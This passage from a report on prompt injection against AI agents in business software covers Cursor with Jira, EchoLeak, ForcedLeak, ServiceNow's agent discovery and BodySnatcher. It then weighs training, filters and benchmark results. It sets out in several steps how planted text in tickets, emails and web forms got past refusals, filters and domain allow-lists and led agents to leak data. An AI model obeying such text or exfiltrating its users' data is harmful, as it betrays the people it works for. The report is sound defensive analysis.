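In a second test, the researchers put dummy credentials for Amazon's cloud service in a folder outside the repository, on the same machine. They turned on a Cursor setting called External-File Protection, but found that it did not stop Cursor from reading files there. Cursor refused several times before a reworded ticket got it to find the credentials and prepare to send them. It did not send them because the researchers had turned off auto-run as a precaution. They concluded that Cursor would have sent the credentials with auto-run on. The first test makes that very likely, but they did not test it.

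The refusals show that the model's training had some effect. However, an attacker can test different versions of a ticket on his own copy of Cursor and send the victim only the one that worked. Zenity Labs reported the attack on 27 June, and Cursor's team replied three days later that it was "a known issue". The team advised users to connect only MCP servers that access trusted content, and to list sensitive files for Cursor to ignore. The first recommendation would rule out any ticketing system that accepts messages from customers. Zenity thought the list of ignored files was worth having but warned against treating it as a guarantee.

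### EchoLeak

EchoLeak showed that an attacker sometimes needed neither a write tool nor a careless approval. Aim Labs, the research team of Aim Security (now part of Cato), devised the attack against Microsoft 365 Copilot. The team contacted Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished a patch in May, and the team went public on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw is registered as CVE-2025-32711.

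The attacker sends an employee an email, which she does not need to open. When she later asks Copilot a question about her work, it searches her mailbox, files and chats for relevant material. The attacker has written the email to appear relevant to many common questions. Once Copilot retrieves the email, the planted instruction makes the model put the most sensitive information in its context into the address of an image. The employee's browser tries to load the image when it displays the answer, which sends the address and the data in it toward the attacker.

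Microsoft had anticipated each part of this attack. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes four defences that the attack had to get past. A classifier screened incoming text for planted instructions, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, the browser loaded images only from a list of approved domains, and Copilot normally cited the material it had used. The researchers found a gap in each one. For example, the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched content from other sites on request, so the browser could send the data to that service, which passed it on.

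Ravia called the attack the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application and said that it did not depend on any specific behaviour by the victim. However, the victim did have to use Copilot and ask something that led it to retrieve the email. The researchers found that this happened for various topics but did not say how often. The attack could take only what was in the model's context, which consisted of the conversation so far, the material Copilot had retrieved and details loaded at the start, such as the user's name. It could not reach files that Copilot had not fetched for that conversation, although some accounts suggest a wider reach.

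Untrusted text had made the model use trusted data without the user's consent, which Ravia proposed calling an "LLM scope violation". In effect, he was describing a confused deputy. He also said that no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. Microsoft told the researchers that the attack had affected no customers, and *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study of the flaw, also records no known use by real attackers.

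### Valid permissions in an unsafe combination

| Case | Entry point | Authority used | Exfiltration channel | User action needed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP (May 2025) | Issue in a public repository | The owner's GitHub account | Pull request in the public repository | Ask the agent to look at open issues; approve its calls or have chosen "Always Allow" | None in the server; Invariant proposed one repository per session |
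| EchoLeak (June 2025) | Email | The employee's access to Microsoft 365 | Image address, passed on by a Teams service | Ask Copilot a question for which it retrieves the email | Microsoft patched Copilot |
| Atlassian MCP (June 2025) | Support ticket | The engineer's access to Jira | Public reply on the ticket | Ask the agent to process the ticket | No announced fix for the attack; new controls for administrators in 2026 |
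| Supabase MCP (July 2025) | Customer's message in a database | A service role exempt from row-level security | Text written into the customer's ticket | Ask the agent to list recent tickets | Read-only mode; advice to keep agents away from production data |
| Jira and Cursor (August 2025) | Jira ticket, possibly copied from an email | The developer's access to files on her computer | Ticket comment or web request | Ask Cursor to help with the ticket, with auto-run on | None announced; Cursor advised trusted sources and a list of ignored files |

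In the Jira, GitHub and Supabase attacks, every permission was valid for its intended purpose. Help desks must accept tickets from strangers, and support engineers must be able to read other tickets and send replies. The harm came from combining these three abilities in one session. An access check determines whether an account may perform an operation on an object, and Jira's checks gave the correct result each time. To prevent the leak, the system would also have had to check whether the person receiving the reply was allowed to see the tickets used to write it.

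Before agents, the engineer made that comparison himself. Jira would have let him paste other customers' tickets into a reply, because his employer relied on his judgement not to. When he has an agent write the reply, he leaves that judgement to a model, which the outsider's text can influence.

Checking products one at a time doesn't reveal the problem either. Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) analysed Zenity's attack by sorting an agent's tools according to which part of Willison's trifecta each one supplies. Snyk's free scanner looks for combinations of tools that supply all three parts. Snyk admitted that the scanner would have missed this combination, because it examined only the MCP servers a user had installed, and the tools that read the files and made the web request were built into Cursor. Snyk then extended the scanner to cover built-in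 tools.

This explanation doesn't cover every part of the five attacks. EchoLeak also depended on mistakes in Microsoft's link filter and its list of approved domains, and Zenity's second test also depended on a protection setting that did not stop Cursor from reading outside files. A vendor can fix faults like these. Microsoft was in a better position than the others to close the whole route, because it ran the mailbox, the assistant and the page that displayed the answer. In the GitHub attack, GitHub ran the repositories and the server, Anthropic supplied the model and the application, and the user decided to connect them. Each could reasonably say that their part had worked as designed.

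Human approval was the only check that Atlassian, Supabase and Willison all recommended. It helps against the ticket attack because an engineer who reads the draft reply will see other customers' details in it. But Supabase predicted that users would tire of approving every call, and some companies connect agents so that nobody has to read each reply. Dejan, who complained about the missing internal notes, was building a system in which an agent would watch for incoming tickets, sort them and send the first response itself.

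## Late 2025: public forms and agents that call other agents

By late 2025, a company could buy agents from the firm whose software already held its records, instead of connecting an agent to its ticketing system through an MCP server. Salesforce, whose software tracks a company's customers and sales prospects, sold Agentforce, a platform for building agents that do sales and service work. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* described these agents as completing multi-step tasks "without constant human intervention". ServiceNow, whose platform runs service desks and other internal processes, had a similar product called Now Assist. About 8,400 businesses use ServiceNow, according to SecurityBrief.

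The vendor of a built-in agent, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, runs every part of the system and can close gaps that GitHub could not have closed alone. But built-in agents read whatever the platform collects, including submissions to public web forms, and some can pass work to other agents.

### ForcedLeak

Salesforce customers can put a Web-to-Lead form on their websites for visitors to enter their details and interests. Each submission goes straight into the customer database as a lead, or potential buyer. Noma Labs, the research team of the security company Noma Security, used such a form to get data out of Agentforce. It reported the attack to Salesforce on 28 July 2025 and published it on 25 September under the name ForcedLeak. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) reproduces the whole report on a web forum.

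The form's name and company fields are short, but its description field accepts 42,000 characters, and Noma planted the instruction there. The text stayed in the database until someone playing an employee asked Agentforce to check the lead, answer the lead's questions and draft an email with the results. Agentforce read the description, looked up the email addresses of the company's leads and wrote them into the URL of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the email addresses to Noma's server.

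Noma presented the employee's request as ordinary, and it probably is. But it made the attack easier, because the employee told the agent to answer whatever the lead had asked, and part of the planted text consisted of questions. Even a model that perfectly separated its user's instructions from a stranger's text might have answered the questions, since its user had told it to. To refuse, it would have had to recognize that the stranger had no right to the other leads' addresses.

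As in EchoLeak, the browser was supposed to load images only from approved domains. Salesforce's list of these included a domain that had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. Noma considered the purchase essential to its attack. However, the list Noma published also approved entire domains belonging to commercial hosting services, so an attacker might have been able to rent space on one of them and send the data there instead, though Noma didn't try this.

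Salesforce took back the expired domain. It also began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for Agentforce, on 8 September according to Salesforce Ben, a news site about the company's products. Agents can no longer send output to addresses that aren't on the list. Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, called the attack a classic case of the lethal trifecta. Both fixes remove the trifecta's third part, the ability to communicate externally, but Agentforce still reads the forms and can still follow instructions in them.

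Salesforce had already made another change on 25 August, when it switched on human confirmation for standard Agentforce actions, such as adding a comment to a customer's case, cancelling an order or resetting a password. Its *Security Advisories* gave prompt injection as the reason. Confirmation could have stopped an attack like the one on Jira, where the agent posted the stolen data as a comment, but it would not have stopped ForcedLeak, where the agent only wrote an answer and the browser sent the data out.

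Noma rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and warned that attackers could also alter customer records, maintain access and move into connected systems. Noma demonstrated only the theft of leads' email addresses, but the worse outcomes are plausible where a company has given its agents the tools for them.

CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reported in April that Capsule Security had found similar flaws in Agentforce and in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Instructions submitted through public lead forms and SharePoint forms made the agents send data to a server the attacker controlled. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), notes that the data got out despite earlier patches. It classifies the case as realised harm, although it describes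 a test by researchers.

PromptArmor advises Salesforce customers to add each address to the list of trusted addresses separately and to avoid patterns that admit any site where the public can post content. It also suggests blocking images from the trusted sites unless the company needs to display them. But Agentforce Coworker, a newer product still in testing, removes all web addresses from its output by default, which gives customers a reason to keep adding entries. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* therefore tells administrators to add every outside source they have connected, and it uses Google Docs, where anyone can publish, as its example.

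### How one agent recruited another in Now Assist

A company can limit what a planted instruction achieves by giving each agent few tools. If the agent that reads tickets has no tool for changing records, an attacker who steers it can't make it change them. ServiceNow's Now Assist undermined this precaution with a feature called agent discovery. When an agent could not complete a request alone, background software found another agent that could and gave it the task.

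Aaron Costello, then chief of security research for online business software at AppOmni, described an attack through this feature in November 2025. He used two agents that ServiceNow supplied with the product. One read, summarised and categorised incident tickets. The other could read, create and update tickets and other task records. The attacker in his test was an employee whose low-level account could file tickets but not read other people's.

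1. The employee files a ticket with a planted instruction in its description.
2. An administrator asks the first agent to categorise the ticket.
3. The agent reads the instruction, which calls for a change that it has no tool to make.
4. The background software finds the second agent, which has a suitable tool, and passes the work on.
5. The second agent opens a ticket that the employee may not read and copies its description into the employee's own ticket.
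6. The employee opens his ticket and reads the copied text.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give the attacker's account the administrator role. Where the platform could send email, he also got an agent to send the contents of records to an outside address. The role change is more serious because the attacker could then log in as an administrator and act without the agents. However, the attacker in the ticket test already had an account, and Costello did not test whether an outsider could start the attack, for instance by sending an email that the help desk turns into a ticket.

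AppOmni calls this a second-order prompt injection. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* summarised it as malicious low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones, which is a little misleading. The first agent wasn't malicious, and both agents had the same access to records. Unless a company configures them otherwise, Now Assist agents act with the permissions of whoever started the interaction, in this case the administrator. The first agent had no tool for editing records. The attacker gained the administrator's permissions through delegated access and the ability to edit records through agent discovery. If a colleague who couldn't open the restricted ticket had asked for the summary, the second agent couldn't have opened it either.

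### The default settings and ServiceNow's answer

Agent discovery depended on three settings, and all three allowed it by default. The language model had to support it, as both models available to customers at the time did. The agents had to belong to the same team, and ServiceNow automatically put agents in one team if a company published them to the same chat channel. Each agent also had to be discoverable, which was the default once a company published it. An administrator could therefore publish a harmless ticket reader and a powerful record editor without deciding that one should be able to call the other.

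Costello wrote that such attacks also require an agent's tools to run fully autonomously, without asking the user to approve each action. He didn't say that ServiceNow supplied the record editor's tools in that mode, and in a later report he found that an agent of the same name asked for confirmation before it created a record. The Hacker News (2025) reported that attackers could exploit default configurations, which is correct for agent discovery but less certain for the whole attack.

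ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to make this clearer. Costello agreed that it wasn't a bug in the AI. He told The Hacker News that it was alarming because it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options".

ServiceNow's argument was reasonable, since the agents stayed within the administrator's permissions and customers could change every setting involved. But a company that gives its ticket reader no editing tool has decided that the agent should not edit, and the automatic grouping reversed that decision, often without anyone noticing. The company could no longer tell what an agent could do from that agent's own list of tools. Because ServiceNow did not consider the behaviour a flaw, it had nothing to patch, and each customer had to find and change the settings.

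Costello recommended that companies run any tool that edits records or sends email in supervised mode, in which a user approves each action. He also recommended leaving one system-wide property off, as it is by default. When it is on, an agent with a single autonomous tool runs all its tools autonomously, including those the company meant to supervise. He further advised splitting agents into small teams, each with only the agents that a specific task needs, and watching for agents that stray from their assigned task.

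Of these measures, separate teams come closest to least privilege. They would have kept the ticket reader away from the record editor even if the administrator wasn't paying attention. Costello acknowledged that a planted instruction could still misuse whatever agents remained in the team. Separation also makes agent discovery less convenient, since an agent can't get help from outside its team. Supervision keeps that convenience, but the administrator must notice that an edit to a ticket is unrelated to his request.

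AppOmni has a commercial interest in the last recommendation, monitoring. On 19 November 2025, it announced a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents and blocks prompt injections (AppOmni, 2025). The other recommendations are settings that customers can change without buying anything.

### BodySnatcher

Costello had found a different way to misuse ServiceNow's agents a few weeks earlier, but AppOmni did not publish it until January 2026. He called it BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420). An attacker with no account could pose as one of an agent's users and give the agent orders, without planting any text for it to find.

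The flaw began in Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's older chatbot, which follows fixed scripts for jobs such as resetting a password. Companies can let employees use it from Slack or Microsoft Teams. ServiceNow must then check that the outside program is genuine and identify the employee. The new connections it added for AI agents used the same fixed secret at every customer, so anyone who learned it could pose as a genuine program at any of them. They also identified the employee by email address alone, without a password or a second factor. With the secret and an administrator's email address, an outsider could talk to the chatbot as that administrator.

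Costello thought these mistakes were a fairly minor risk by themselves. An attacker could send the support staff a message that seemed to come from the administrator, but their replies would go to an address the attacker didn't control. The risk became much greater because one of the chatbot's internal scripts could run any active AI agent that the impersonated user was allowed to use, even one the company had never published to a chat channel. ServiceNow had also given every customer an example agent that could create records in any table of the database.

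In the demonstration, Costello told the example agent to create a user account and give it the administrator role. He then set a password through the ordinary "forgot password" page and logged in. Assigning the role required the account's internal identifier, which Costello could not have supplied because he saw none of the replies. The agent had the identifier because it created the account and assigned the role in the same task.

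The agent's tool was in supervised mode, so the agent asked for confirmation before each change. Costello never saw these requests either, so he waited a few seconds and sent an approval, again as the administrator, and the agent went ahead. He recommended supervised mode as a defense against the ticket attack, where the real administrator would have seen the request. It gave no protection here because the platform was already treating the attacker as the administrator.

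BodySnatcher is more like a stolen access token than a planted instruction. The platform identified the attacker to the model as an administrator, and the model did what a real administrator could have asked. The attack didn't depend on the model treating a stranger's text as its user's request.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by replacing the shared secret and removing the example agent. Customers who hosted the software themselves had to install an update. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the official record of the flaw, appeared on 12 January. GCVE's copy, *CVE-2025-12420*, includes an assessment that lists no known exploitation. The copy classifies the weakness as "execution with unnecessary privileges", which fits the example agent better than the failed identity check.

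The removed agent had the same name as the record editor in Costello's ticket attack. If it was the same agent, ServiceNow removed it about three weeks before AppOmni published that attack. Customers can build equally powerful agents, and agent discovery would work with those too.

Costello called BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. It was severe, since it gave an attacker full control of a company's platform, but it relied on an ordinary authentication failure, and AppOmni sells protection against such attacks. His main advice was to require a second factor whenever the platform links an outside identity to an employee's account, which would have stopped the attack at the impersonation stage. He also recommended reviewing every new agent before deployment. Companies should switch off agents they don't use, because BodySnatcher could reach an active agent that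 nobody had deployed. ServiceNow can list agents that have been idle for more than 90 days.

### How many stages the attacks had

In January 2026, Brodt and colleagues compared ForcedLeak with 35 other studies and incidents. They sorted what happened in each into seven stages, adapted from the "kill chain" that security analysts use to break down an intrusion:

- Initial access: the planted text reaches the model.
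- Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to do something that its training or instructions forbid.
- Reconnaissance: the model examines what data and tools are within reach.
- Persistence: the text survives beyond a single exchange, in the model's memory or in a stored document or email.
- Command and control: the attacker sends the model new instructions while the attack is under way.
- Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, users or systems.
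- Actions on objective: the attacker gets what he wants, such as stolen data.

Brodt and colleagues use "privilege escalation" in an unusual way, to refer to the model's willingness to act. In the Now Assist attack, the attacker instead gained a tool and another person's permissions. Brodt and colleagues count one agent triggering another as lateral movement. The Now Assist attack fits that description, but their table does not include it.

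Their paper gives different totals for the longer attacks. According to its abstract, at least 21 of the 36 cases covered four or more stages, while its introduction puts the number at 15 or more. The paper's count by period settles the matter:

| Period | Cases | Two or three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
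| Total | 36 | 14 | 13 | 9 |

The cases total 22, and the abstract gives a minimum of 21. The introduction gives 15, which matches the number of cases from 2025 and January 2026 alone. No case had more than five stages. The paper describes recent incidents as involving five stages, but four was more common in the latest period.

The increase is real within this set of cases, but it is weak evidence about attacks in general. Brodt and colleagues call the cases "prominent" and "popular", and they don't describe a search method or a rule for inclusion when they introduce them. Demonstrations of longer attacks are more likely to attract attention, so a set of prominent cases may include too many of them. The comparison with 2023 also relies on only three cases. From 2024 to the latest period, the share with four or more stages rose from 7 of 12 (58%) to 15 of 21 (71%), and choosing a few different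 cases could have removed that difference.

An attack can have a higher count without being more elaborate. One of ForcedLeak's four stages in the table is persistence, because the planted text stayed in the customer database until an employee asked about the lead. EchoLeak is also counted as persistent, because its email waited in a mailbox. Business systems are built to store messages, so an attack through one can gain a stage without extra effort by the attacker.

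Lateral movement is a better indicator of how far the damage can spread. It occurred in none of the 3 cases from 2023, 3 of the 12 from 2024 and 8 of the 21 from the latest period. One of the eight is Zenity's attack on Cursor through a Jira ticket.

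## 2025 to 2026: training models and filters to resist planted instructions

Salesforce's list of trusted addresses protects Agentforce, and separate agent teams protect Now Assist, but neither measure helps an engineer who connects Claude to Jira. A model that reliably ignored planted instructions would protect every product built on it, including integrations added later. Users would also lose no functions. The agent could still read strangers' tickets, post replies and call other agents, but it would do so only when its user wanted it to. Developers have therefore tried to stop the attack in the model itself or in a filter in front of it.

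### Three methods and their costs

One method is to train the model to rank the sources of its instructions. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, and text that a tool returns has no authority. Developers give the model examples that contain planted instructions and train it to carry on with the user's task. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of doing this. Developers can train the model to repeat the actions it took when the same document contained no planted instructions, or to prefer a response that served the user over one that served the attacker.

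Ranking instructions works best when the planted text clearly conflicts with the user's request, but on a help desk the two often don't conflict. An engineer who asks an agent to process a ticket wants it to act on a stranger's request, within unstated limits. The ForcedLeak attack began with a similar request.

Another method leaves the model unchanged and adds a classifier, usually a smaller model, that screens each email or document before the agent reads it. A company can add a filter to an existing product, but filters miss some attacks. Microsoft had one in front of Copilot, and EchoLeak got past it. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* argues that small filters will always have this weakness, because the larger model behind them can interpret text that they cannot. A filter as capable as the main model would narrow that gap, but it would make every request slower and more expensive.

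The third method is adversarial training. Developers attack their own model, usually with another model that writes planted instructions automatically. They keep the attacks that work and train the model to resist them. He and colleagues write the usual score for one practice run as

U × (1 − A)

where U is 1 if the agent finished the user's task and 0 if it didn't, and A is 1 if the agent carried out the attacker's task. The agent scores a point only if it finishes its own job and ignores the attacker's. If the score left out U, an agent could do well by stopping whenever a document looked suspicious.

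Even this score is crude, because an agent gets 0 whether it obeys the attacker or ignores the attack but gives up on its task halfway. The score therefore doesn't show the model which step was wrong. In tests by He and colleagues, a small Llama model trained this way on attacks from existing tools finished 26% to 30% of its ordinary tasks, down from 40% before training. The promise that users would lose no function therefore depends on how well developers train the model.

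### Published defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a defence with a fixed set of planted instructions written before the defence existed, but a real attacker can rewrite instructions that fail. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. The 12 included trained models and filters. Some of the 12 were meant to stop users from misusing a model rather than to stop strangers from steering it.

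Nasr and colleagues included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had little to gain from finding that such defences fail. They assumed that the attacker knew how the defence worked and had plenty of computing power, and they tested whether a defence could be broken rather than how much effort it would take. An outsider with one target and little feedback would find it harder to break a defence. They still thought filters were worth having, because filters are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

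He and colleagues later found that adversarial training may work less well when the training attacks come from a more successful tool. They ran two existing attack tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. One tool's attacks succeeded on 69% of the tasks and the other's on 33%. They then trained a copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had seen. The copy trained on the more successful tool's attacks did worse, carrying out the attacker's task in 19 of 40 cases at its weakest, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. The same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups.

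They say this happens because an attack tool tends to repeat a trick that works and change only the wording, so the model trains on thousands of versions of a few tricks and stays vulnerable to others. Their own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attack tool an extra reward for using a technique it hasn't used before. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether what it has just read contains an instruction and whether the action serves the user's request.

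He and colleagues tested the result on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks not used in the training. The table gives their averages for Qwen3-4B over five standard attacks. PromptGuard and PIGuard are filters.

| Defence | Attacker's task carried out | User's task finished under attack | User's task finished with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
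| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| PIPETTE | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% |

The filters did not reduce the number of tasks this model finished when there was no attack, but under attack they stopped it from finishing many of its users' tasks. When they flag an email, they discard all of it, including the part the user needed. An attacker could exploit this on a help desk to get genuine messages discarded. The agent trained with PIPETTE ignored the planted text and kept the rest. A Llama model trained the same way carried out the attacker's task in 0.4% of cases.

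Attackers who kept rewriting their text did better. The researchers gave them about 250 tries at each of 40 tasks. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the researchers picked these tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. Against three models trained with PIPETTE, the attackers succeeded on zero to four of the 40 tasks (up to 10%), depending on the model. The four successes were against GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model already trained to rank its instructions. Before the PIPETTE training, the same attackers had beaten it on 37 of the 40 tasks, so ranking alone had given it little protection against persistent attackers.

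PIPETTE has not yet faced a test as hard as the one Nasr and colleagues set. A small model with 4 billion parameters wrote the attacks, without instructions specific to PIPETTE. Results for an older defence, Meta-SecAlign, show how much the strength of the attack can matter. In He and colleagues' study, the attackers beat a small Llama model with that defence on 5 of the 40 tasks, whereas Nasr and colleagues broke Meta-SecAlign on AgentDojo in almost every case. The comparison is loose, because the small Llama model resisted most of the attacks even with no defence. But it is a good reason to treat the 10% as a result against one modest attacker, not a limit on what any attacker could do.

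### The public competition

Most companies use commercial models, whose developers combine several of these methods and publish few details. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested such models in a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

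The organisers prepared 41 scenarios in which an agent was partway through a task for its user. Each participant wrote the text for one place that an outsider might control, such as an email or a comment on code. In most scenarios, the attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and then hid it from the user in its final answer. In one scenario, the text had to make an assistant that was checking for urgent emails mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

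Attacks succeeded most often against agents that worked through tools, as the Jira and Agentforce agents do. The success rate was 4.8% for these agents, 3.1% for agents that operated a computer screen, and 2.5% for coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link, possibly due to chance, between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, and concluded that the developer's training mattered more.

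The 0.5% attack success rate can make Claude Opus 4.5 look safer than it is. Attacks still succeeded against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. The rate also includes every failed experiment, since participants could test a text, read the agent's answer and submit the attempt for judging only if it seemed to work. Across all the models, 3.2% of all attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of those submitted for judging.

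Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn, because participants could see the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers rarely know this much. But the rates are averages over participants of very different skill, and a few skilled people influenced the results disproportionately, so a skilled attacker could exceed the average even without the extra information.

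The competition also showed that attacks that beat one model often work on others. When the organisers tried 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 against the other models, between 44% and 81% worked on each model. One family of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that better training would not be enough and called for defences built into the whole system. The co-authors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so some of the people who train these models share that view.

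### Results in business software

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated copies of more than 50 products, including Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and Atlassian's tools. In 1,998 of the tests, an ordinary user asked for something legitimate while an outsider tried to steer the agent. An attack counted as successful only if the simulated system showed the damage, such as data in the attacker's account. The table gives the attack success rate for six combinations of model and agent software, overall and in two kinds of business work. CRM stands for customer relationship management, which Salesforce's products support.

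| Agent software and model | All 14 fields of work | Workflow | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google ADK with Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 65.9% | 69.9% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK with GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 63.1% | 66.4% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK with GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 50.8% | 53.8% |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 26.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 35.8% | 40.6% |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 42.4% | 32.4% |

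In customer service, the rate was 23.4% for Claude Code and 75.1% for Google's agent. OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 had a lower overall rate than Claude Code in these results, although Chen and colleagues call Claude Code the most robust agent.

These rates are much higher than the competition's, mainly because Chen and colleagues selected the attacks. They developed attacks against an agent running GPT-5.1, kept the ones that worked, and then used those on every other agent, so the rates measure how often a proven attack works on a different agent. Many of the attacks also tampered with the descriptions of the agent's tools or with its stored skills, which a stranger filing a ticket can't do. Across all the attack tests, text planted only in places such as emails and messages worked about 20% of the time on Claude Code, 22% on OpenAI's software with GPT-5.4, and 27% on Google's.

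Almost all the agents refused when Chen and colleagues asked them directly for the same harmful results. They could recognise the harm when someone stated it openly, but often missed it when it arose from several steps that each looked like normal work. The agents were especially vulnerable to data theft in CRM, where copying a customer's record and sending an email are both routine, and a model has to work out that a particular email should not contain the record.

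The results also weaken the claim that one fix in the model would protect every product. With GPT-5.2, the overall attack rate was 46.7% in OpenAI's agent software and 35.6% in OpenClaw, while the share of ordinary tasks completed was similar, at 80.5% and 78.5%. Keeping OpenAI's software but switching to the newer GPT-5.4 lowered the attack rate only to 40.0%. Chen and colleagues suspect that running tool calls one at a time helps, because OpenAI's and Google's agents often carried out a harmful action in a batch of calls and refused only afterwards.

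### The developers' own figures

Developers publish some results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The newest detailed prompt-injection figures come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes. An attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. The 15-attempt rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

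TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, reports that the test consists of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that cover coding, tool use and operating a screen. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States after Claude models came close to a perfect score on an older test. The partners make the test more credible, but the figures for Meta's and OpenAI's models still come from a competitor's report.

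Anthropic's card also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is a strong result, but it doesn't show that the success rate is zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of those such an agent meets, attacks could succeed in about 2% of all scenarios and a test of this size would still have a reasonable chance of finding none. The result also applies to Anthropic's own software, so a company that runs the same model in another vendor's agent may not get the same protection.

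Claude Opus 4.5's attack success rate varied widely between tests. It was 0.5% in the public competition. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that a single "very strong" attack succeeded 4.7% of the time in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. For browser use, Anthropic gave its own automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment, and 8.0% of the attacks succeeded against the model alone. Older safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, and improved ones to 1.4%. The reduction from the improved safeguards was larger than the difference between Opus 4.5 and the weakest Claude model in that test, which had a rate of 13.8% without safeguards.

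Attack success also depends on the kind of work the agent does. VentureBeat reported from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that every attack failed in one restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. A buyer therefore can't use the coding figure to judge how well an agent that handles tickets would resist attacks.

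### From one attempt to a hundred tickets

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem. A short calculation shows why. Suppose each planted instruction has a 1% chance of success, the attempts are independent, and an attacker files 100 tickets. All of them fail with probability 0.99^100, which is about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

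1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

With a rate of 0.2% per attempt, the same calculation gives 18%.

Real attempts are not independent. In the developers' test of Opus 4.6, the success rate was 17.8% per attempt. If attempts were independent, eight would give a 79% chance of at least one success, but the measured rate reached 78.6% only by the 200th attempt. This is probably because the average combines very different cases. Some texts almost never work in a given scenario, however often the attacker sends them, while others usually do. In the extreme case, if 1% of texts always worked and the rest never did, an attacker who sent the same text 100 times would have a 1% chance of success, rather than the 63% chance that independent attempts would give.

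Attempts also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker, who can learn from each failure and reuse whatever works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker who has found a text that works could send it to many companies that use the same model in a similar way. He can also rehearse on his own copy of the product, as Zenity's researchers did with Cursor. The first ticket that reaches a company may then have a much higher chance of success than any published average.

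David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection, and tells organisations to treat it as a residual risk that no product or appliance can eliminate and to beware of vendors who claim to "stop" it. Developers largely accept this. The Decoder reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Developers argue that falling attack success rates still matter, and Anthropic presents its new browser safeguards as a substantial improvement in safety.

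Both positions are reasonable, and David C also wants developers to make attacks harder. A lower success rate forces an attacker who can't rehearse elsewhere to make more attempts, and he recommends logging failed tool calls because they may reveal the attacker during those attempts. But the success rate doesn't measure the damage from a successful attack, which depends on what the agent can do. David C therefore puts more weight on ordinary software that limits the agent's actions whatever the model decides. He writes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

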